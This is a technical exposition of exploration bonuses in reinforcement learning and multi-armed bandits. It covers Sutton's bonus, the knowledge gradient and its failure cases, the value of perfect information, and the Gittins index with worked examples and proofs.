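Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton used the term "exploration bonus" for the amount $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried an action in a given situation and $\epsilon$ is a constant. The agent adds the bonus to the reward when it updates its estimates, including updates from experience it simulates in its own model of the world. It can therefore plan a sequence of actions that leads to one it hasn't tried for a long time.

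Sutton compared versions of the agent with and without the bonus in mazes that changed. In one experiment, a short path closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened, and both versions found the new path after about 800 more steps. In another, only a long path existed for the first 3,000 steps, and then a shortcut appeared while the long path stayed open. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. A blocked path forces an agent to search, but the agent without the bonus had little reason to leave a path that still worked. Before the shortcut appeared, the agent with the bonus earned reward at a slightly lower rate, and Sutton expected it to eventually do worse than the other version in a maze that never changed.

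Sutton's justification was that actions untried for a long time have "uncertain consequences". The square root fits this because, if an action's reward drifted as a random walk, the standard deviation of the agent's belief about it would grow with the square root of the time since the last trial. But this argument only concerns the amount of uncertainty. Sutton set by hand the factor $\epsilon$ that converts uncertainty into reward, and the formula does not account for whether the agent could use what it finds.

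Leslie Kaelbling's interval estimation (1993) is closer to Lai and Robbins. In *Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning*, Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto (2002) describe it as an exploration bonus based on the upper bound of a confidence interval for an action's value. For the two arms with one success in three pulls and nine in eighteen, the upper bounds of a standard 95% interval for proportions are 0.79 and 0.71, so the rule pulls the newer arm. Subtracting each arm's observed success rate gives bonuses of 0.46 and 0.21. These scores never exceed 1, unlike those of UCB1, and an arm's score stays the same while the chooser pulls other arms.

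In that second respect the rule is closer to a value-of-information rule than UCB1 is, but the same property makes it fragile. Suppose an arm with a true success rate of 0.7 begins with three failures, which lower its upper limit to 0.56. If another arm succeeds 60% of the time, the chooser may never return to the first. A Bayesian with a short horizon might accept that risk knowingly, but under this rule the loss results from a confidence level fixed in advance.

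### Deriving the bonus, and describing it

In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) sought a sounder basis for bonuses like Sutton's. They combined a statistical model of uncertainty about the world with a method for turning that uncertainty into exploratory behaviour, and tested it against Sutton's system in mazes with movable barriers. As Ishii and colleagues explain, the agent gradually forgets what it has seen, and its prior gives a high probability that a barrier will disappear, so checking a barrier becomes more attractive the longer it goes unobserved.

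This method derives a bonus from beliefs, but the bonus may not measure the value of information. The method plans by certainty equivalence, treating the current average estimates as if they were true. Duff and Barto trace this heuristic to a 1965 report by Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller, who warned that it contains no trade-off between immediate gain and information. The heuristic may therefore never try a good policy that looks bad at the start.

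In a hypothetical example, a shortcut saves four steps if it is open and wastes two if a barrier blocks it. Between one trip and the next, the barrier has a 1% chance of vanishing for good. A certainty-equivalent agent, which plans with the current probability $q$ that the shortcut is open, will try it when $4q > 2(1-q)$, which happens 41 trips after it last saw the barrier. But if ten trips remain, an open shortcut saves 40 steps in all, so trying it once is better than never trying it when $40q > 2(1-q)$, which happens after only five trips. The certainty-equivalent agent eventually goes back because the shortcut's expected reward has risen, but it gives no weight to being able to use the discovery again.

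Duff and Barto's own proposal was to borrow that weight from the Gittins index. Their difficulty was that in a general Markov decision process an action also moves the agent to a new physical state, so actions are not arms. They got round this by considering one state at a time:

1. Find the policy that would be best if the average estimates were true, and assume that the agent follows it everywhere except in the present state.
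2. For each action available now, treat the whole excursion that it starts, up to the next return to this state, as one pull of an arm. The excursion has a random length and a random total reward.
3. Compute the Gittins index of each of these arms, take the action with the highest index, update the beliefs, and repeat from wherever the agent has landed.

The index includes the value of information because it accounts for how the agent could use the result on its next visit. If the agent never returns to the state, the information has no value in the local model, which is a sensible limiting case. Duff and Barto said the scheme captured only some aspects of the value of information, and they reported no experiments with it.

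Kaelbling (1996) gave the plainest statement of the interpretation that same year in *Gittins Allocation Indices*, part of a survey with Michael Littman and Andrew Moore. Kaelbling describes an arm's index as combining its expected payoff with "the value of the information that we would get by choosing it". Gittins had derived the index two decades earlier, and Kaelbling doesn't show by calculation that the second part exactly equals the value of information. Kaelbling also notes that nobody had found a counterpart of the index for problems with delayed rewards, which Duff and Barto were trying to develop.

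*Dopamine Bonuses* (Kakade and Dayan, 2000) instead describes bonuses as typically heuristic responses to a problem too hard to solve exactly. The paper is about the dopamine cells of the midbrain, whose firing follows the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. The cells also respond to novel stimuli that predict no reward, and Kakade and Dayan suggested that this extra activity carries a bonus that guides exploration. *Dopamine* (Kakade and Dayan, 2002) describes bonuses as "fictitious" quantities and separates several kinds. A novelty bonus counts an unfamiliar situation as rewarding, and can lead an agent to explore too much. A shaping bonus, taken from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), adds $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ when the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function of the state. The additions cancel over a complete trial, so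 they leave the best policy unchanged. Recordings from a cat that heard an unfamiliar tone show a burst of firing followed by a dip, which is roughly the pattern a shaping bonus would produce. The data gave no sign of an ongoing bonus like Sutton's, though the monkeys' tasks left them little to explore.

The shaping bonus has nearly the same form as the exact bonus, since both are changes in a function of the state. Kakade and Dayan assume in their model that $\phi$ is high for novel stimuli. To make the expected change a value of information, they would have to use belief states for $s$ and the optimal values of those states for $\phi$, with the discount factor in the right place.

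Later authors started from the connection between exploration bonuses and the value of information, or proved parts of it. In 2008, Frazier and co-authors studied the knowledge gradient, a rule for choosing experiments. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) presents this rule to scientists as a way to maximize the value of information from each experiment. Cserna and colleagues published their interpretation of index rules in 2017, and in 2024 Lidayan and co-authors analysed reinforcement learning bonuses as corrections to an agent's misjudged value of information. Chang and Lai had already connected the confidence bounds of Lai and Robbins's school with the Gittins index in 1987, and Russo returned to that connection in 2019 for patient agents.

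## The bonus for one more observation

The exact bonus depends on the optimal value $V$, which is usually infeasible to compute. The knowledge gradient replaces $V$ with the value the chooser's beliefs would have if learning stopped after the next pull. In *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016), Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook trace the idea to Gupta and Miescke's 1996 work on choosing which alternatives to test before a single final choice. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted it in 2012 to problems where every test also earns a reward, as in a bandit.

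Someone who will learn nothing more can do no better than pick the arm with the highest expected reward and keep pulling it. With discounting, the stop-learning value of a belief state is therefore

$$V^{\text{stop}}(b) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_j \bar\mu_j(b).$$

Putting $V^{\text{stop}}$ in place of $V$ in the null-action identity gives the bonus

$$\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V^{\text{stop}}(b')\mid b,a] - V^{\text{stop}}(b)\Big) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\nu_a(b), \qquad \nu_a(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \bar\mu_j(b') \mid b,a\big] - \max_j \bar\mu_j(b).$$

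The quantity $\nu_a$ is the knowledge gradient, the expected rise in the best posterior mean after one pull of arm $a$. The factor in front is the total weight of all later pulls, which is $n-1$ when $n$ undiscounted pulls are left.

For normally distributed beliefs and rewards, $\nu_a$ has a closed form. Let $m_a$ be the arm's expected reward, $C_a$ the highest expected reward among the other arms, and $\tilde\sigma_a = \sqrt{s_a^2 - s_a'^2}$ the standard deviation of the arm's new estimate as the chooser sees it before the pull. Then

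$$\nu_a = \tilde\sigma_a\, f\!\left(-\frac{|m_a - C_a|}{\tilde\sigma_a}\right), \qquad f(z) = z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The absolute value is there because a pull can help in two ways. It can lift a trailing arm above the leader, or drop the leading arm below the runner-up, and for a symmetric distribution the two cases give the same formula.

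Suppose the noise variance is 1, arm A has belief N(0, 1) and arm B has belief N(0.5, 0.1). The change in A's estimate after one pull has a standard deviation of 0.707, which gives $\nu_A = 0.100$. For B the standard deviation is only 0.095, so its estimate is very unlikely to fall by the 0.5 needed to change the choice, and $\nu_B$ is about $10^{-9}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 9, so A scores 0 + 0.90, B scores 0.50, and the chooser pulls A. Without discounting, the rule selects A only when at least seven pulls remain.

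This bonus is the exact value of information in a modified problem where the chooser sees only the next reward. When two pulls remain, the original problem is effectively the same as the modified one, because the result of the last pull comes too late to use. The knowledge gradient therefore gives the same 0.058 as the earlier two-pull example.

In longer problems, the knowledge-gradient bonus can be too large because it compares learning now with never learning. In the earlier example, where one pull reveals an arm completely, it is 1.08, while the exact bonus is 0.378.

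The score is also not an index, because $C_a$ depends on the other arms. A's bonus is 0.90 when B's expected reward is 0.5, but with the same knowledge about A, the bonus would be 2.54 if B's expected reward were 0 and 0.23 if it were 1.

### When one observation cannot change the choice

The bonus can also be far too small. Suppose one arm has belief Beta(1,1), another has a known mean reward of 0.7, and $\gamma = 0.99$. As before, a single observation of the uncertain arm cannot raise its mean above 0.7, so its knowledge gradient is zero and its score is 0.5. The chooser therefore pulls the known arm, learns nothing, and faces the same comparison in every later period.

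Now consider a plan that tries the uncertain arm up to twice, switches to the known arm at the first failure, and keeps the uncertain arm for good after two successes. Its expected rate would then be 0.75, worth 75 in total discounted reward, against 70 for the known arm. The plan is worth

$$0.5 + 0.99\Big[\tfrac12 \times 70 + \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac23 + 0.99\big(\tfrac23 \times 75 + \tfrac13 \times 70\big)\Big)\Big] = 71.4,$$

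which is 1.4 more than pulling the known arm forever. A plan that could also drop the uncertain arm later would gain more.

Edwards and colleagues give the general condition for a knowledge gradient of zero. When rewards have an upper limit, a trailing arm's knowledge gradient is zero exactly when even the largest possible reward would not raise its estimate above the leader's. The leading arm's is zero exactly when even the smallest possible reward would not lower its estimate below the runner-up's. Normally distributed rewards have no limits, so their knowledge gradient is always positive, although it can be negligible.

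The root of the trouble is that the value of several observations can exceed the sum of their separate values. For a single later choice between the uniform arm and the 0.7 arm, one free observation is worth nothing, two together are worth 0.0167 and three are worth 0.025. Knowing the success rate exactly would be worth 0.045. Noisy rewards exaggerate the effect. The next table is for an arm with belief N(0, 1) and noise variance 100, beside a known arm that pays 0.5:

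| Observations of the uncertain arm | Value for one later choice | Value per observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000005 | 0.000000005 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.182 | 0.0002 |

The value of information therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as observations accumulate, so it is not concave. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, show that it is "eventually concave" once the alternatives have had enough measurements. Before that point, spreading observations evenly over many identical alternatives can be wasteful, and it is often better to ignore some of them. Suppose there are 100 arms like the noisy one in the table and the chooser can make 100 observations before picking one. Observing every arm once gives an expected reward of 0.25 from the final pick, while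 observing only ten arms, ten times each, gives 0.46.

Frazier and Powell's remedy, KG(*), calculates the average value per observation for each possible number of observations of an arm, and values the arm by the largest of these averages. For the noisy arm in the table, the largest average is about 0.0013, at roughly 40 observations, so the arm no longer looks worthless. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, an annotated list of papers by Powell and co-authors, reports good results for the method when the slow start is pronounced.

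The economists Radner and Stiglitz had already proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. According to *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001), this holds when there are finitely many states and signals, and when the signal probabilities and the best response to each signal change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. A little information then moves the chooser only slightly from the action that was best without it, so the gain is almost nothing. Since free information never has negative value, any information that is useful at all must show increasing returns over some range.

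This theorem does not apply when the amount of information is the number of normally distributed observations, treated as a continuous quantity, because the signals under different states separate too quickly near zero to satisfy the smoothness condition. In several economic models that measure information this way, its value is concave. But Chade and Schlee construct a decision with a quadratic payoff in which the value is convex throughout, so every further observation is worth more than the last.

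The value of information can be concave in general if the amount of information is measured differently. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount by how far the observation is expected to move beliefs, for example by the expected reduction in entropy, and assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful experiment of each size. A coin toss between two experiments then has the average of their sizes and the average of their values, so the value curve cannot bend upwards. In the example with the 0.7 arm, a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning the success rate exactly would be a very small experiment with positive value. The decision-maker in a bandit problem cannot choose that experiment, because the arm supplies one success or failure at a time, and the first one has no value on its own.

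### Perfect information about an arm

An older bonus avoids this blind spot because it is calculated as if a single pull revealed everything about the arm. Dearden, Friedman and Russell introduced it in *Bayesian Q-Learning* (1998) for reinforcement learning problems in which actions also change the agent's situation. Q-learning estimates the total future reward that will follow each action in each situation. Dearden and colleagues replaced each estimate with a probability distribution and used the distributions to calculate a "myopic" value of perfect information for each action.

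In a bandit, the corresponding quantity per later pull is

$$\mathrm{VPI}_a = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu_a, C_a)\big] - \max_j \bar\mu_j.$$

It differs from the knowledge gradient only in using the arm's true mean $\mu_a$ instead of the estimate after one more reward. Learning that the leading arm is worse than the runner-up, or that another arm is better than the leader, counts as a gain. In Q-learning the estimates are already of total future reward, so the bonus needs no factor for later periods. The method is myopic because it accounts only for how the discovery would change the choice in the present situation.

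For the uniform arm beside the 0.7 arm, the value of perfect information is 0.045 per pull. Multiplying by 99 gives a bonus of 4.5, more than enough to get the chooser to try the arm. But perfect information is worth at least as much as one noisy observation, and often much more, and the formula does not include the noise variance. The noisy arm in the table has a value of perfect information of 0.198. At $\gamma = 0.9$ its bonus would be 1.8, well above the immediate loss of 0.5 in expected reward, even though learning anything useful takes dozens of pulls and the discounted weights of all later pulls sum to only 9.

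The knowledge gradient measures only the value of what one more observation would reveal, while the value of perfect information treats one pull as if it revealed what infinitely many pulls would. A better estimate has to account for how the chooser might act on several results in turn. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* does this by simulating sequences of actions and results, using the posterior to help draw them, and finds that the deeper lookahead leads to better choices than Dearden and colleagues' method.

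### Choosing an arm that is worse in both respects

Edwards and colleagues found that the knowledge gradient sometimes pulls a dominated arm, which the Gittins index rule never does. They call an arm dominated if another arm has a higher expected reward and the chooser has less data about that other arm, so that the other arm is better both for earning and for learning. This fault is stranger than the excessive caution about exploring that might be expected from the knowledge gradient's neglect of later observations.

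Suppose two yes/no arms both start at Beta(1,1), and the first has failed once and the second twice. Their expected success rates are 1/3 and 1/4. Another failure would lower the first arm's rate to 1/4, which only ties with the second, so its knowledge gradient is zero. A success would raise the second arm's rate to 2/5, above 1/3, so its knowledge gradient is ¼ × (2/5 − 1/3) = 1/60. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the first arm scores 0.33 and the second scores 0.25 + 9/60 = 0.40, so the rule selects the second arm even though it has failed more often.

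This happens because the bonus credits a leading arm only for bad results, which could displace it from the lead, and a trailing arm only for good ones. When success rates are below one half, a success moves the estimate further than a failure does, which favours the trailing arm. If the second arm now succeeds, it becomes the leader with an expected rate of 0.40 and its bonus drops to zero, while the first arm's score rises to 0.63. The chooser therefore switches to the first arm immediately after the second has succeeded. An optimal chooser would not switch, since an optimal arm in a yes/no bandit remains optimal after a success.

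Edwards and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Non-dominated KG keeps the original scores but forbids pulling a dominated arm.
- Positive KG changes the leading arm's bonus. It counts results that would raise the leader's estimate by more than its present lead, in place of results that would lower it by more than that. In the example, the first arm's bonus becomes 0.25 and its score 0.58, above the second arm's 0.40.
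- KG-index (KGI) compares each arm separately with a sure payment $\lambda$ and finds the payment that would make a chooser with one chance to learn indifferent, $\lambda = \bar\mu_a + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}[\max(\bar\mu_a' - \lambda, 0)]$, where $\bar\mu_a'$ is the estimate after the pull. This is a true index, and the two arms score 0.46 and 0.35.

None of the three accounts for more than one future observation. The KGI score of a uniform arm at $\gamma = 0.99$ is only 0.663, so a chooser using it would still pick the arm that pays 0.7.

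Edwards and colleagues compared these rules with the optimal Gittins policy on arms with uniform priors and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99. With two arms, always pulling the arm with the best expected reward loses between 0.64% and 1.77% of the optimal reward, and the knowledge gradient and its three variants all lose less. Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, does much worse on these discounted problems, losing 1.3–4% with two arms and 6–15% with ten. Non-dominated and positive KG improve on the original KG with two arms. With ten arms they perform almost the same as the original, because some arm usually has an expected success rate above one half and the original is then unlikely to pull a dominated arm.

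The fault shows clearly under priors that favour low success rates. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the original rule gets worse as the prior moves from Beta(1,1) towards Beta(1,10), until even pure exploitation does better. Forbidding dominated arms recovers much of the loss, positive KG recovers more, and KGI performs well throughout. Low success rates are normal in web advertising and direct mail, so the unmodified rule is a poor choice there. All three remedies also earn more than the original rule when rewards are exponentially distributed.

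### Comparisons with approximate Gittins indices

Ryzhov and co-authors had tested the knowledge gradient on normally distributed rewards, for which it never chooses a dominated arm because they are symmetric and unbounded. According to *Additional readings*, the rule slightly outperformed Chick and Gans's approximation to the Gittins index, the best available, even on discounted problems where the exact index is optimal. Only interval estimation was competitive, and it needed careful tuning.

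That comparison reflects the approximation more than the Gittins index itself. Edwards and colleagues repeated it with the exact index included, on ten arms with N(0, 1) beliefs. With precise observations and $\gamma = 0.9$, the Chick–Gans approximation lost more than 38% of the optimal reward. It seems to be accurate mainly for arms with plenty of data, but discounting gives the most weight to early pulls, when data is scarce. An older approximation by Brezzi and Lai often did better. The knowledge gradient came closest to the optimum when observations were precise, because one pull then reveals most of what there is to learn about an arm.

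Ryzhov and co-authors also ran problems with 50 undiscounted pulls, for which they tuned the discount factor in the Gittins approximation by hand. A constant discount factor makes the chooser explore as eagerly near the end as at the start. Edwards and colleagues instead set it to $(n-1)/n$ when $n$ pulls remain, so it falls from 0.98 with 50 pulls left to 0 on the last one. With this adjustment, and noise as large as the prior uncertainty, the Brezzi–Lai rule performed similarly to the knowledge gradient, slightly worse over short horizons and better over long ones. The knowledge gradient beat KGI over horizons of about 60 pulls or more. It also extends to arms with correlated beliefs, which Ryzhov and co-authors considered one of its main advantages.

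### Finding the best arm

Much of the work on the knowledge gradient concerns Gupta and Miescke's original problem, where the chooser makes a fixed number of observations and only the final choice earns a reward. Because there is no immediate reward to add, the rule observes the arm with the largest $\nu_a$. The knowledge gradient is also a standard tool for choosing which expensive experiment or simulation to run next, and Powell notes in *The Knowledge Gradient* that people in that field call it an "acquisition function".

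Frazier, Powell and Dayanik proved in 2008 that with normal rewards this rule is "asymptotically optimal", meaning that it observes every arm infinitely often and so eventually identifies the best one. Observing the arms in rotation has the same property. Yang, Gao and Ho (2023), in *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm*, studied how fast the probability of a wrong choice shrinks. It falls exponentially with the number of observations, but they proved that under the knowledge gradient the rate is generally not the best possible. The rule observes the best arm too rarely and the others too often.

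Suppose one arm has mean 1, ten arms have mean 0, and the noise variance is 1. Under their formulas, the knowledge gradient ends up dividing its observations equally among the arms, and the probability of a wrong choice falls roughly as $e^{-n/44}$ after $n$ observations. The optimal division gives 24% of the observations to the best arm, which takes part in every comparison, and 7.6% to each of the others. The probability then falls roughly as $e^{-n/34.6}$, so the knowledge gradient needs about 27% more observations to reach the same exponent. These are long-run rates, while *On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of error after a finite number of observations.

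Yang and colleagues' improved rule, iKG, still looks one observation ahead, but it maximizes the expected increase in the probability of choosing the best arm rather than in the highest posterior mean. That probability has no closed form with several arms, so iKG approximates it by comparing the leading arm with each of the others. Yang and colleagues prove that the rule still achieves the fastest possible rate.

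The new criterion treats every wrong choice as equally bad, so it is no longer in units of reward. But for fixed arm means, the expected loss from a wrong choice shrinks at the same exponential rate as the probability of making one. In the long run, iKG therefore also loses less reward than the rule that maximizes the reward value of each observation as if it were the last.

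## The Gittins index: a bonus that equals an expected change in value

The Gittins index simplifies the exact bonus by replacing the other arms with one guaranteed payment. Unlike the knowledge gradient, it includes everything the chooser might learn after the next pull.

### The retirement problem

Suppose a chooser has one uncertain arm and can retire in any period, which means taking a lump sum $M$ and never pulling again. Write $s$ for the present belief about the arm, $r(s)$ for its expected immediate reward, and $S'$ for the belief after one more pull. The best achievable value satisfies

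$$V(s;M) = \max\big\{\,M,\;\; r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S';M)]\,\big\}.$$

A lump sum of $M$ is worth the same as a payment of $(1-\gamma)M$ every period forever, so retiring is like switching permanently to a known arm that pays this amount. The chooser loses nothing by making the switch permanent. Edwards (2019) points out in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* that the known arm never changes, so if it is the better choice now, it will still be the better choice next period.

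The chooser should pull when the lump sum $M$ is tiny and retire when it is huge. Scully and Terenin prove that raising $M$ by one unit raises the value of the problem by at most one unit, because the chooser may collect the lump sum late or never. Retiring therefore becomes steadily more attractive relative to pulling as $M$ grows, so the optimal choice switches only once. Let $M^*$ be the smallest lump sum at which retiring is optimal. The Gittins index is the equivalent payment per period, $\nu = (1-\gamma)M^*$.

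The bonus follows in three lines. At $M^*$ the chooser is indifferent, so the two options are worth the same:

$$M^* = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S';M^*)].$$

The value of the problem is the larger of these two equal amounts, which gives

$$V(s;M^*) = M^*.$$

Now subtract $\gamma M^*$ from the left side of the first line and the equal quantity $\gamma V(s;M^*)$ from the right. The left side becomes $(1-\gamma)M^*$, which is the index:

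$$\nu = r(s) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(S';M^*)] - V(s;M^*)\Big).$$

The Gittins index is therefore the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected change in value from one pull. This is the earlier null-action identity applied to the one-arm problem at the point of indifference. It is exact and includes the value of every later pull the chooser might make.

The derivation also holds when $s$ is not a belief. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, work through an example of an arm that moves at random among four states, with known probabilities and known rewards of 16, 19, 30 and 4. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the indices are 21.25, 20.37, 30 and 13.24. The chooser has nothing to learn about this arm, but the state that pays 4 still has a bonus of 9.24 because the arm can move to a state that pays more.

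In an ordinary bandit the bonus has no such component, because the estimated mean does not change on average. Someone who had to keep pulling the arm forever would expect $r(s)$ per period, however uncertain the arm's mean was. The whole bonus comes from being able to stop in response to results, so the bonus is a value of information.

### Two arms worked out

Take again the arm that pays 1 every time with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0 every time, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A good arm is worth 10 after the first pull, while a chooser who finds a bad one retires with $M$. At indifference

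$$M^* = 0.3 + 0.9\,(0.3 \times 10 + 0.7\,M^*),$$

so $M^* = 3/0.37 = 8.11$. The index is

$$\nu = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.9\times 0.7} = 0.811,$$

and the bonus is 0.811 − 0.3 = 0.511. The identity gives the same number. With probability 0.3 the pull raises the chooser's prospects from 8.11 to 10, and otherwise it leaves them at 8.11, so the discounted expected change is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.89 = 0.511.

Learning the success rate of an arm with a uniform prior takes many pulls. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the arm's index is 0.703, so the chooser is indifferent between playing it and retiring with a lump sum of 7.03. After a failure the chooser retires with that amount, and after a success the problem is worth 7.48. The value rises by 0.225 on average, and discounting this rise by one period gives a bonus of 0.203.

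A single success raises the arm's expected rate only to 0.667, which is still below 0.703, so the knowledge gradient at this comparison point is zero. The entire 0.203 bonus comes from how the chooser can use later results. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the index rises to 0.870, so a chooser following the Gittins rule tries the uniform arm when the alternative yields 0.7, while one following the knowledge gradient never does.

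### Why the same pull was worth 1.08

Beside a known arm paying 0.6, the information from one pull of the 0.3 arm was worth 1.08, about twice the Gittins bonus. Both figures come from one formula. For a chooser who can retire with $M$, the gain from learning now rather than never is

$$\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V(S';M)] - M\big) = 0.9 \times 0.3 \times (10 - M).$$

An arm that always pays 0.6 is worth $M = 6$, and the formula then gives 1.08. At $M = 8.11$ it gives only 0.511, because a discovery is worth less to someone who already has a better alternative.

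The chooser makes the same decision using either the index or the uncertain arm's score, which is its expected reward of 0.3 plus the value of the information. Either figure is compared with the known arm's reward. The score is 1.38 when the known reward is 0.6, 0.84 when it is 0.8, and 0.57 when it is 0.9. Because the score falls as the known reward rises, the two are equal at only one point, which is the index. The score is therefore above the known reward exactly when the index is.

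With more than one uncertain option, the comparison point can change the decision. Scully and Terenin show this with Pandora's box, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A searcher pays to open boxes, then keeps one prize. Suppose an open box holds 10, and opening each of two closed boxes costs 1. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5. Each is otherwise empty.

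Opening box 1 is expected to improve on the 10 in hand by ½ × 4 − 1 = 1, and opening box 2 by 1/5 × 8 − 1 = 0.6. But it is better to open box 2 first and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, which is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order.

The Gittins index of a box is instead the smallest prize in hand that would make opening the box no longer worthwhile. The index is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, which ranks them correctly. Comparing both boxes with the same actual alternative ranks them wrongly because it ignores that a searcher disappointed by one box can still open the other.

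### The index theorem

In Scully and Terenin's statement of the theorem that Gittins and Jones proved, a policy is optimal if and only if it always selects an arm with the highest index. The result was a surprise. Scully and Terenin repeat Peter Whittle's story of a well-known researcher who heard of the solution and objected that the problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

The theorem has four main conditions.

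- The chooser pulls one arm at a time and decides only which arm to pull. They cannot influence how the pulled arm develops.
- Arms that the chooser does not pull stay as they are. A chooser who leaves an arm can therefore come back later and find the same opportunity, so, as Chakravorty and Mahajan put it, no decision is irrevocable.
- The arms are independent. Wang (2023), in *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations*, weakens this condition. The rewards themselves may be dependent, provided that the information available from the different arms satisfies a conditional form of independence.
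- Discounting is geometric, with the same factor $\gamma$ for every period of delay.

Arms with known but changing payments show why the discounting matters. Arm A pays 4 on its first pull, 6 on its second and nothing afterwards. Arm B pays 5.5 once and then nothing. If two undiscounted pulls remain, A's best average is 5 per pull and B's is 5.5. But starting with B brings only 5.5 + 4 = 9.5, while pulling A twice brings 10, because the pull spent on B leaves no time to reach A's second payment. With geometric discounting and no final period, the chooser can take B's payment first and both of A's later, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ this order is better. Waiting shrinks all of A's payments by the same factor, so A's index stays the same.

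The theorem implies that adding a third arm never reverses the optimal order of the other two. This is hard to see from the Bellman equation, where a new arm changes the exact bonus of every existing arm.

### Weber's proof with prevailing charges

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a proof that shows how a score can ignore the other arms and still be optimal. In the proof, a casino charges for each pull of an arm and lets the player stop at any time. The fair charge is the highest fixed charge at which the player can still break even in expectation. It equals the Gittins index because paying $\nu$ for each pull is equivalent to giving up a sure payment of $\nu$ each period.

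A player who pays the fair charge will want to stop once results push the arm's index below that charge. To keep the player playing, the casino then lowers the charge to the arm's new index and never raises it again. The charge at any point, called the prevailing charge, equals the lowest index the arm has had so far. No strategy makes an expected profit against it, because the casino never lowers the charge more than it must. A player breaks even in expectation if and only if they never leave an arm while its index is above its prevailing charge, because leaving then gives up an expected gain.

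For the 0.3 arm, the charge starts at 0.811. On the first pull the player expects to lose 0.811 − 0.3 = 0.511, which is the exploration bonus. If the arm is bad, its index and the charge both drop to 0. If the arm is good, its index rises to 1 but the charge stays at 0.811, so the player makes 0.189 on every later pull. Those profits have a discounted value of 1.70 and a probability of 0.3, so their expected value is 0.511. The bonus is thus the expected loss on this pull that the chance of later profits makes up for.

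Now let the player choose among several arms, each with its own prevailing charge. No arm yields an expected profit, and because the arms are independent, results from one can't help the player time their pulls of another. The total reward expected under any plan is therefore at most the total charge the player expects to pay.

The next step is to find the plan under which the player pays the most in charges. The charges on each arm never rise from one pull to the next, and they depend only on that arm's own results. Discounting makes earlier payments count for more. The player therefore pays the largest discounted total by always pulling the arm with the highest prevailing charge.

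Pulling the arm with the highest index achieves this. The player also never leaves an arm in a favourable state, because if the arm had the highest charge and its index has since risen above that charge, it still has the highest index. The player therefore breaks even, so the total reward equals the largest total charge the player could pay under any plan, and no other plan can earn more.

In the example with a known arm paying 0.6, if the uncertain arm turns out to be good, the player pays 0.811 in every period, worth 8.11 in total. If it is bad, the player pays 0.811 once and 0.6 from then on, worth 6.21. The average, 0.3 × 8.11 + 0.7 × 6.21, is 6.78, which matches the optimal value found earlier from the Bellman equation.

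Gittins's original proof used an exchange argument, which shows that moving pulls of a lower-index arm ahead of pulls of a higher-index arm cannot help. *Four proofs of Gittins' multiarmed bandit theorem* (Frostig and Weiss, 2016) presents these two proofs alongside Whittle's, which uses Lagrangian duality, and one by Bertsimas and Niño-Mora, which describes the region of achievable performance.

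### The bonus grows with uncertainty

In *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, Gittins and Wang (1992) argued that if two arms have equal expected rewards, the more uncertain one should have the larger Gittins bonus, which they called the learning component. They proved this for several kinds of arm, the main ones being yes/no arms with Beta priors and normal arms with normal priors. In both cases, the index falls as prior information increases, with the expected reward held fixed.

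The following yes/no arms all have an expected success rate of 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Belief | Standard deviation of belief | Gittins index | Learning component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.289 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.224 | 0.635 | 0.135 |
| Beta(3,3) | 0.189 | 0.601 | 0.101 |
| Beta(5,5) | 0.151 | 0.568 | 0.068 |

From the first row to the last, the standard deviation falls by nearly half and the learning component by two thirds.

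*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (Yu, 2011) extends the result to a broad class of reward distributions, including the exponential and Poisson. The central idea is that one pull moves a vague belief further than a firm one. It takes the estimate for the Beta(1,1) arm to 1/3 or 2/3, but the estimate for the Beta(2,2) arm only to 0.4 or 0.6. Both pairs average 0.5, but the first is more spread out.

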